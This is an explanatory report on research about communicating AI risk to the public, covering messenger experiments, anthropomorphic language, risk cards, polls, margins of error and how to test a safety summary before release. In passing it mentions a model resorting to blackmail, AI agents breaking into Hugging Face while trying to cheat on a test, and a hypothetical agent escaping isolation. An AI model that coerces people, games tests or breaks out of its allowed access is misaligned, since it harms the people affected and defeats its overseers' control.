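Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a survey experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read a short text by either a scientist or a journalist that was favourable or unfavourable about AI's effects on the environment, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

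The unfavourable text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The favourable text raised it by about 20 points with either speaker. The speaker affected only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted a fridge with AI. The texts also changed beliefs much more than policy views. The unfavourable text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about five points on a scale of the same length.

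This is good evidence that content can matter more than the messenger, but the two messengers were very similar. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both texts carried scientific authority. A company defending its product and an employee who has just quit in protest differ much more.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is closer to AI safety but is weaker evidence. Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei to support its claims about catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in and reported a sizeable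 persuasive effect.

Engagious used no control group and also changed other parts of the script. For example, it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. So nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from dropping the executives. But the firm's explanation is plausible, because an event that has already happened gives sceptical listeners evidence besides the speaker's word.

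Zhang (2026), in *Data for*, describes an experiment with a more suitable comparison. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post came from one of six sources: scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. Participants rated its credibility, their fear of AI and their trust in AI. The paper describes the design and raw data but does not report the findings. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could miss small differences, and Chinese readers' views of their government may not be a good guide to how people elsewhere see theirs.

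Independent scientists may have less of an advantage as speakers than they expect. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that American adults viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. Those views were less politicised than views of climate scientists, so both parties may be more willing to listen to an AI scientist than to a climate scientist. The experiment on the nuclear ban treaty showed that official arguments can change opinions, but it doesn't show that people would believe a government about its own AI tests.

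None of this shows who the best speaker is, but the safest choice is probably someone who did the work, can answer questions about it, and tells the audience who pays them.

### Whether human-like language misleads readers

Many researchers object to anthropomorphic language, which attributes human qualities to a machine, as in "the model thinks". They worry that it exaggerates what AI can do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, adds that such language can obscure the human decisions behind a system.

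*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human-like language changes people's opinions of it. The analysis covered 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science, who answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages. Four packets contained neutral articles, two about the language models behind chatbots and two about the systems that recommend films and products. In each pair, one packet used human-like language and the other avoided it. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet, labelled "Doomsday", contained extracts from articles about catastrophic risks, including Anthropic's account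 of a model that resorted to blackmail.

When Hou and colleagues combined the two subjects, the evidence on 12 of 13 measures favoured the view that human-like language made no meaningful difference. The last was inconclusive. The measures included how people shared out blame for harm caused by AI and whether they feared losing control of it. The Doomsday packet, by contrast, clearly changed some views. These are the average changes on five-point scales:

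| What people rated | After the Doomsday packet | After the four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| How good AI is for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that people may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The survey used different statements about losing control before and after the reading. The later ones, such as that people may be unable to turn AI off, were harder to agree with, so agreement fell in every group. The last row therefore doesn't show that reading about catastrophe made people less afraid of losing control. Agreement fell least among the Doomsday readers, a hint that the packet made them more worried. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and found the result on control inconclusive. The questions about safety testing changed too, but the question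 about society stayed the same, so its result is the easiest to interpret.

Confidence in testing has fallen, which should concern anyone who publishes test results. A frightening account of AI may also make people doubt those trying to measure the danger.

Based on this experiment, writers have some freedom to use phrases like "the model decides" in an explanatory article. The results don't justify "went rogue", which describes a machine in human terms and also makes a claim about what happened. They also don't show how years of such language might affect readers. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, and a few more people passed after reading the human-like version of the articles on language models (175 of 200, against 162). The difference could be due to chance, and there was almost none for recommendation systems, but it would be worth testing whether human-like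 language makes technical writing easier to follow.

### Lists of risks and explanations of failures

Popular chatbots usually display a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond “AI Can Make Mistakes”*, tested whether people who use chatbots for health information would benefit from knowing more. Of their 500 American participants, 116 saw only the standard disclaimer. The other 384 read a series of cards, each with a named risk, an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. Some read about general risks and others about risks specific to health. Some also read cards on why the failures happen, for example that a chatbot produces text from probabilities and often cannot trace a statement to its source.

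On a five-point scale, trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 among people who saw only the standard line and 2.73 among those who read the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did. The explanations of how failures arise had no statistically significant additional effect, although trust was slightly lower among people who read the explanations.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants concluded that they should be careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how. Some drew wrong conclusions. One participant saw a chatbot mention a user's age and inferred that it was secretly collecting data.

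Among people who saw no cards, those who knew least about how chatbots work trusted chatbots most, and the cards lowered trust most among the least knowledgeable. This looks like progress, but Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with only two questions and did not test whether people made better decisions. People who trust every answer less have not necessarily learned to spot the bad ones. The cards reduced people's preference for chatbots over a web search for medical questions, but not for companionship.

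Explanations may still be useful. The researchers took the wording from academic lists of risks without adapting it for the public, so a clearer explanation might have worked better. A card might also help more if it ended with an action to take, such as "Before changing a dose, ask a pharmacist."

Short warnings can sometimes improve what people can do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a general warning helped some participants resist an AI that then tried to change their minds. That is more useful than making people more worried, although resisting an AI is an improvement only when its arguments are bad.

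### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity, AI's present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none.

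The headlines about threats to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured it. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. In the second experiment, they lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, where people in all groups thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

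This is strong evidence that people do not have a fixed supply of worry about AI. But a minister with time for only one bill has to choose which danger to address, even though people can rate every danger as serious. According to the review of anthropomorphism, the effects on funding and regulators' attention are still unsettled.

Extinction warnings may be a poor way to mobilise people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Engagious found in its first round that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so campaigners may not need to frighten people to win their support. But popularity is a bad reason to include or omit a subject when the aim is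 to inform the public. If there is good evidence for a catastrophic risk, people should hear about it even if the information doesn't move them to act.

### A book talk at Harvard

Public events give speakers much more room than a headline does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI would threaten humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

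*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on matching surveys that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies continued largely unimpeded, and the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because it was already near the maximum.

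The change depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Newcomers may have learned something experts already knew, or experts may have been better at spotting weak arguments. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, and ten experts are too few to conclude much from.

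People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical. Before the talk, their average estimate was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, though that question did not mention unimpeded companies. About half the audience is missing from the comparison, and those who stayed to answer again may have liked the talk more. Some may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even though the survey was anonymous. The speaker and the moderator ran the study and reported these limits.

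Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from answering the same questions twice in an evening. If a future event is oversubscribed, the organisers could allocate places by lottery and also survey the people who don't get one. That would measure the effect of the talk on people who wanted to hear it, though not on everyone else.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure belief, not understanding. Nobody knows the true probability, so a higher estimate can't be counted as more accurate. Greater confidence isn't always a sign of better understanding either. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, reading any of the texts made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, perhaps because they found the subject more complicated than they had expected.

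### Reach and learning

Coxon's 169 million views measure reach, and they include repeat views and views by people who scrolled past the posts. Heavy coverage can also reach fewer people than followers of AI news expect. Most of Engagious's participants, for example, had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in before their session.

Worry is easier to measure than learning, and campaigners often report it instead. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These changes were self-reported, moments after people read material designed to concern them. The responses don't measure whether anyone could explain a risk correctly or whether the concern lasted a week.

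The same distinction applies to longer formats. Millions of people may see a video or a film, but the number of views doesn't measure what they understood. A citizens' assembly, in which a cross-section of the public hears evidence and debates it, reaches very few people directly but gives them time to question experts. Organisers usually choose the members partly by lottery, which avoids the worst problem with the Harvard audience, although people can still decline the invitation. School programmes may be the easiest to test properly, because pupils rarely choose their lessons and a school can randomly assign classes to take the programme this term or next. In each case, the organisers would need to ask questions with right and wrong answers, and repeat them some weeks later.

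### Showing whether a message informs or persuades

A message can be true in every sentence and still be designed to lead people to one conclusion. Engagious openly set out to find a compelling case for safety rules. The case it found starts with present problems such as lost jobs, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, warns of future catastrophe and ends with regulation. The firm kept the parts that moved people and replaced those that did not. Someone trying to inform the same audience would have kept some facts that were less helpful to that case, for example that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test and that OpenAI had left out important safeguards.

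Engagious also tested an opposing script about the benefits of AI and found it full of weak arguments. The comparison would have been fairer if AI optimists had written that script.

Open persuasion is legitimate, and democracies depend on it. Persuasion becomes unethical when a campaigner poses as a neutral guide, because people examine an explanation less carefully than an argument. The campaigner then largely makes their decision for them without their knowing it.

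Communicators can show whether they are trying to inform or persuade by stating who paid for the message and whether they favour a policy, and by keeping any appeal for action in a separate section from the findings. They can also ask someone who disagrees with them to check the text before publication, and report any objection they did not accept. If they tested several versions, they can publish all of them so that readers can see whether they chose the clearest or the most persuasive.

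Senders can tell whether they aim to inform or to persuade by deciding in advance what would count as success. Suppose an audience understands every point in a message and then opposes the policy its sender supports. If the sender wanted to inform, the message has succeeded. A sender who would call this a failure is trying to persuade, and should tell the audience so beforehand.

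## Measuring what the public understands

Anyone who wants to inform the public has to check afterwards what people understood. Most surveys about AI don't measure this. They cover what people have heard, how they feel or what they want the government to do, but journalists often report the answers as evidence of understanding.

### Five things that pass for understanding

| What a survey measures | Sample question |
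|---|---|
| Awareness | How much have you heard or read about AI? |
| Self-rated knowledge | Do you understand the basics of how AI works? |
| Correct knowledge | A model has a time horizon of 27 hours. Can it work for 27 hours without a break, or does it succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours? |
| Ability to use information | Inspectors checked every data centre that a country declared and found no violations. A friend says this proves the country is keeping the agreement. What would you tell the friend? |
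| Opinion | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? |

Only the questions about the time horizon and the inspectors have right and wrong answers. Someone could truthfully say they have heard a lot about AI, feel well informed and think it is developing too fast, and still answer both questions wrong. People may also know a fact without being able to use it. A reader who has learned that inspectors visit only declared sites may still not notice the flaw in the friend's argument.

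Awareness can rise for years without much change in opinion. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of American adults who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 33% in summer 2023 to 48% in February 2026. Pew shortened the question in 2026, but the figure had already reached 47% under the old wording. The share who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 52% in 2023 and 52% again in June 2026.

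Public awareness of AI and concern about it sometimes rise together. Between December 2022 and summer 2023, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points, and the share who had heard a lot about it rose by seven. Gallup (2026) found familiarity with AI and negative views of it rising together, especially among adults under 30, 47% of whom now believe AI does more harm than good. These figures don't measure whether people had learned anything true about AI.

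### Two polls from September 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presented a September poll of American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults for CBS News the same month. Most wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

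CBS News asked what should happen, while AP-NORC asked only about the present pace of AI development. A journalist could easily miss this difference and report both results as "Americans want to slow AI". But someone can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a slowdown, perhaps because they expect other countries to ignore it.

The polls also give different impressions of how much Americans care about competing with China. CBS News found that most people think the United States must develop AI faster than China. When AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be for the government, slightly under half rated competing with China as extremely or very important. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* described a poll in which registered voters had to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries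 like China. Only two in ten chose rapid development.

People can agree with almost any goal when they don't have to give up another for it, so a question that makes them choose tends to produce a lower figure. But the Fox News question didn't let voters say they wanted both caution and a lead over China, and the CBS News results suggest that many do. Some may have a coherent position, such as wanting both countries to slow down while America stays ahead. Others may not have noticed any tension. A poll would have to ask people to explain their answers to tell these groups apart.

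Offering a "not sure" option can also change the results. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% chose that option. Almost the same share as in AP-NORC's poll, 63%, said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 19% chose the right pace and 2% too slowly. AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its respondents. This suggests that people without a view tend to pick "about right" when a survey has no "not sure" option, though the two polls were seven months apart and worded differently.

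AP-NORC and YouGov also recruit their respondents differently. AP-NORC uses the AmeriSpeak panel, which recruits from randomly selected households. YouGov relies on people who have signed up to take its surveys online, and corrects for how they differ from the population. Random recruitment is the sounder starting point, but most people who receive an invitation ignore it. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025), which describes a survey of another randomly recruited panel, gives a response rate of 91% among the panel members contacted, but only 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had since left it.

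Neither poll tested whether respondents knew what safety evaluations are or who carries them out. About eight in ten told AP-NORC it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. They could have given that answer whether they thought current controls worked perfectly or thought there were none, so it shows what they want but not what they understand. Both polls covered only the United States, so they are no guide to opinion elsewhere.

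### What a margin of error covers

CBS News reported a margin of error of ±2.5 percentage points. The margin allows for sampling error, meaning the luck of who was picked. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the usual formula is:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of people and *p* is the share giving a particular answer. Pollsters normally use 50% for *p*, because it gives the widest margin. With 2,051 people, the formula gives about ±2.2 points.

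The reported margin is wider because of weighting. If a sample contains half as many young men as it should, the pollster counts each of them twice. This corrects the balance, but it lets a few unusual young men shift the result more than they otherwise would. Statisticians measure this extra uncertainty by the increase in variance, which is proportional to the square of the margin. Since (2.5 / 2.16)² is about 1.34, weighting raised the variance by about a third. The 2,051 interviews therefore gave about as much precision as 1,500 from a simple random sample.

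Some pollsters publish this ratio, called the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) gives 1.67 for a survey of 1,320 adults about AI, with a margin of ±3.48 points. Readers can estimate the ratio for other polls by the same method. It explains why AP-NORC (2026) reported a wider margin for its June poll than AP-NORC (2026) did for its smaller one in April:

| Poll | Adults interviewed | Reported margin | Equivalent simple random sample |
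|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, April 2026 | 2,596 | ±2.6 | about 1,400 |
| AP-NORC, June 2026 | 3,040 | ±2.8 | about 1,200 |
| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 | ±2.5 | about 1,500 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | ±3.48 | about 800 |

Not every pollster makes this allowance. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published, reports a margin of error of ±2.2 points for a weighted survey of 2,000 adults. That is the margin for a simple random sample of the same size, so the survey is probably not more precise than the CBS News poll, despite its smaller reported margin.

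Even a correctly calculated margin of error does not account for people misunderstanding the question. Suppose a pollster asks whether people have heard of a "system card". Only 5% have, but another 15% say yes because they are thinking of a graphics card. The poll will put awareness at about 20%. With 2,000 people, the margin around that figure is ±1.8 points, and with 200,000 it is ±0.2. The larger poll gets no closer to the true 5%, because the additional people misunderstand the question at the same rate.

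One survey respondent may take "AI" to mean a chatbot and another a weapon. Before the survey begins, pollsters can catch many such misreadings by asking a few dozen people to explain the question in their own words. Readers who see only a percentage and a margin of error can't tell whether the pollsters did this.

### Confidence and tested knowledge

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults that measured both perceived and actual knowledge of AI. In the survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, and their average score was 48%.

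Someone guessing at random on true-or-false statements would average 50%. A score near that doesn't necessarily mean that the public knows nothing, because it also depends on how hard the statements were and whether people could answer "don't know". If people chose "don't know" for a quarter of the statements, for example, a score of 48% would mean they were right about 64% of the ones they judged. Common misconceptions can also push a score below 50%, because people who hold them pick the wrong answer more often than people who guess.

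The comparison between groups is easier to interpret, because everyone judged the same statements. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%, one point above the average for all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that use seems to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. People who are already confident may also be more willing to use AI. Either way, if a developer asks its regular users whether a safety notice was clear, their answers will probably overstate how well they understood it.

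The Rutgers survey also suggests that opinions can move a long way for reasons other than learning. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By summer 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. It is more likely that people came to associate AI with different politicians and companies than that Democrats learned about its faults while Republicans learned about its merits. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

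*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that sorts measures of AI literacy into knowledge tests, self-ratings and assessed projects. Another review it cites found that few measures cover both practical skill in using AI and understanding of its effects on society.

Validating a test of public understanding means collecting evidence that it measures what its designers intended. They might check whether people who have taken a course on AI score higher, and whether people who take the test twice get similar scores. But a test that is valid for one purpose may be useless for another. A student could answer every question about how language models learn and still misread an incident report, because understanding the report depends on knowing how often something happened and under what conditions.

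### A survey built from reported failures

Li and colleagues studied which failures of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) people could anticipate. They wrote two short scenarios for each of 12 types of failure, starting from an earlier classification that drew on publicly reported incidents. In one scenario, a cook asks a chatbot for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and the chatbot suggests a dish made with a cereal that contains nuts. The researchers called the chatbot Waso so that people's feelings about real products such as ChatGPT would not affect their answers.

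Eight specialists in responsible AI checked the scenarios, with four assigned to each. They first chose the types of failure they thought explained the outcome, then read the researchers' explanation and said whether they agreed with it. At least three of the four agreed in 21 of the 24 cases. The researchers discussed the other three among themselves and moved two of them to a different type.

Li and colleagues describe the survey as validated, but in a limited sense. The specialists confirmed what each scenario depicts, and reading the explanation probably made it easier for them to agree. Nobody has yet shown that people who answer well use AI more safely.

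The 960 American participants took the survey online in summer 2025. Each read one randomly assigned scenario in one of two versions. Some read only the situation and had to describe something that could go wrong. Others also read what the chatbot did and judged how likely that behavior was in real life. The open question was a good design because a list of possible failures would have given away the answers.

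Of the answers to the open question, 28% described poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% described invented facts. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, developers' misuse of data, or developers' failure to explain what a model cannot do. They mostly described failures they could see on the screen. One participant considered AI unbiased and "fact based", which suggests even some visible failures had gone unnoticed.

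The scenarios also revealed knowledge that a general question had missed. When participants explained their views of AI's overall impact, those who mentioned any harm mostly named broad ones such as job losses, weaker thinking skills and environmental damage. When given a specific situation, participants also thought of injuries and financial losses. People who read about the friend with an allergy worried about physical harm whether or not they had read about the cereal. So a survey that asks only about "the risks of AI" will underestimate what many people know.

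People may still have known about risks they didn't mention. Participants were asked to name something that could go wrong, and someone who knew about both invented facts and data misuse would naturally mention the likelier one. Li and colleagues add that most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which may have made participants less likely to think of malicious users. A follow-up question such as "What else could go wrong?" would help distinguish people who didn't know of other risks from those who stopped at one answer.

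The sample was also unusual. The recruitment notice mentioned AI, and 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew study that the researchers cite. Only 20 people saw each version of each scenario, so a percentage for a single version could be wrong by more than 20 points by chance alone.

The survey's main gap for AI safety is that all 24 scenarios involve chatbots or similar tools. None describes an AI agent breaking into a computer system, so the survey cannot measure whether people understand an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. The same method could easily cover such incidents. A new scenario could describe a developer testing hundreds of agents that are supposed to be isolated from one another, then ask what could go wrong and how the developer would notice.

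### Briefing people before asking them

In a standard poll about an unfamiliar treaty, respondents say whatever comes to mind. Researchers at the University of Maryland try to avoid this by having respondents read a short briefing online and judge arguments for and against each policy before making a recommendation. Experts with opposing views check beforehand that the briefing is accurate and that each side's arguments are the strongest available.

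*Americans on Nuclear Weapons* (Kull, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019) used this method with 2,264 registered voters. One question was about New START, a treaty due to expire in 2021 that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Respondents learned that the treaty set equal limits for both countries, allowed each 18 on-site inspections a year and could be extended for five years if both agreed.

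The argument for extending New START was that it would help avoid a new arms race, and 84% of respondents found this convincing. The argument against, which only 44% found convincing, was that Russia had violated another treaty and did not deserve a reward, and that America should keep its options open. In the end, 82% favoured an extension, including 77% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats.

Because 84% and 44% add up to 128%, at least 28% of respondents must have found both arguments convincing. A standard poll would have recorded them only as supporters or opponents. A government benefits from knowing that many supporters see merit in the other side's case, since they may be the first to withdraw their support if Russia is caught cheating.

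Briefed respondents are also more likely to give an answer. Voice of the People's *Nuclear Weapons* describes a standard 2016 poll on whether America should ever use nuclear weapons first, in which 16% expressed no opinion. In the Maryland survey, 97% of the briefed respondents chose one of three policies on the same subject. The questions differed, and some people may have felt obliged to choose after reading so much, but their answers were still more considered than a first reaction.

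The drawback is that briefed respondents no longer resemble the public. Outside the survey, hardly anyone reads a balanced briefing on New START, and people usually hear arguments from politicians they already like or dislike. Kull and colleagues removed the names of officials and experts so that respondents would not simply follow their party. Such cues matter in public debate, as the experiment on the nuclear ban treaty showed. The 82% figure therefore estimates what voters would think after reading this particular briefing, and it would be a poor forecast of how they would react during a political campaign.

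The choice of text matters even when both sides have approved it. The argument against New START did not cover whether 18 inspections were enough to catch cheating, so respondents had little help in thinking about that question. The wording of the final question matters too. Two-thirds of respondents supported adding smaller nuclear warheads to submarine missiles to match Russia's, but when asked about the general principle, more thought a basic ability to retaliate was enough than thought America had to match each type of weapon.

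Everyone in the survey read the introductory briefing, so there is no way to tell how much it changed their views. If the researchers repeated the method for an AI agreement, they could brief only a randomly chosen half of the sample, then ask that half a few factual questions, such as whether inspectors could find an undeclared data centre. Support among those who answered correctly would be far more informative than the overall figure.

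Governments need both standard polls and surveys that explain the issue before asking about it. A minister should use a standard poll to find out whether a slowdown would be popular next month, but a survey on whether people would accept the remaining doubts about verification has to explain those doubts first.

### Testing a safety summary before release

Suppose an institute has drafted a one-page summary of the test in which a model refused all 300 requests for help with hacking. The institute wants to know whether readers will understand the result and its limits. Asking them whether the page is clear would measure only self-rated knowledge, so the institute needs questions with right answers.

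Someone other than the summary's author should write these questions, starting from a list of what readers need to take away. The most likely misreadings make good wrong answers. For example, readers could choose between "the model never helps hackers", "the model refuses nearly all requests like the ones tested", "the model is safer than its rivals" and "not sure". At least one question should ask readers to apply the result to a new situation, such as whether they can predict from it what would happen if a hacker kept rewording a request. Another could ask them to explain the finding to a friend in one sentence. Two people who don't know which version each participant read should mark those sentences, because an author will tend to think readers understood when they didn't.

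The institute should then assign participants at random to the new summary, its usual kind of summary or an unrelated text of similar length. The last group shows how many people can answer correctly from prior knowledge or luck. If 50% of that group and 55% of the new summary's readers get a question right, the readers have learned very little from it. The institute should recruit people with all levels of education, which the test of the Impact Assessment Card did not ensure, and the invitation should not mention AI.

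The institute would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 60% to 70%. It should also test them again about two weeks later, because readers may remember that the model refused every request long after they have forgotten that nobody tested reworded requests. A same-day test, like the surveys at the Harvard book talk, can't detect this forgetting. If a third of participants don't return, each group has to start with about 540 people, or 1,620 in all. Answering questions also helps people remember, so a few hundred more people should read the summary and take only the later test.

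The institute should ask about trust and worry in separate questions and keep the answers out of the comprehension score. It should also ask about trust in the figure separately from trust in the institute, since vague statements of uncertainty have affected the two kinds of trust differently. It should randomize the order of the questions, because someone who has just struggled with a quiz may report less trust in whoever set it.

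Nobody knows how worried a reader ought to be, so a change in worry is hard to judge by itself. The institute could solve this by inventing a second result. Half the readers of the new summary would see that the model refused all 300 requests, and the other half would see that it agreed to 30 of them. Readers of the worse result should be more worried. If both halves are equally worried, they are reacting to the subject or tone rather than the finding. The institute would have to tell everyone afterwards which result was real.

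It should also decide in advance what results would make it rewrite the page. It might require that at least 70% of readers can state the test's main limit and that no more than 10% believe the model never helps hackers. A small fall in trust is no reason to reject a version that meets this standard.

A developer that has promised to report incidents within six business days cannot wait two weeks for a retest. It can test its standard format beforehand with invented incidents and fill in the facts when a real one happens. A quick check with 20 or 30 readers on the day would still catch the worst misunderstandings. That is too few people to estimate a percentage, but if five of them think a contained test failure means their own data has leaked, the sentence has to change.
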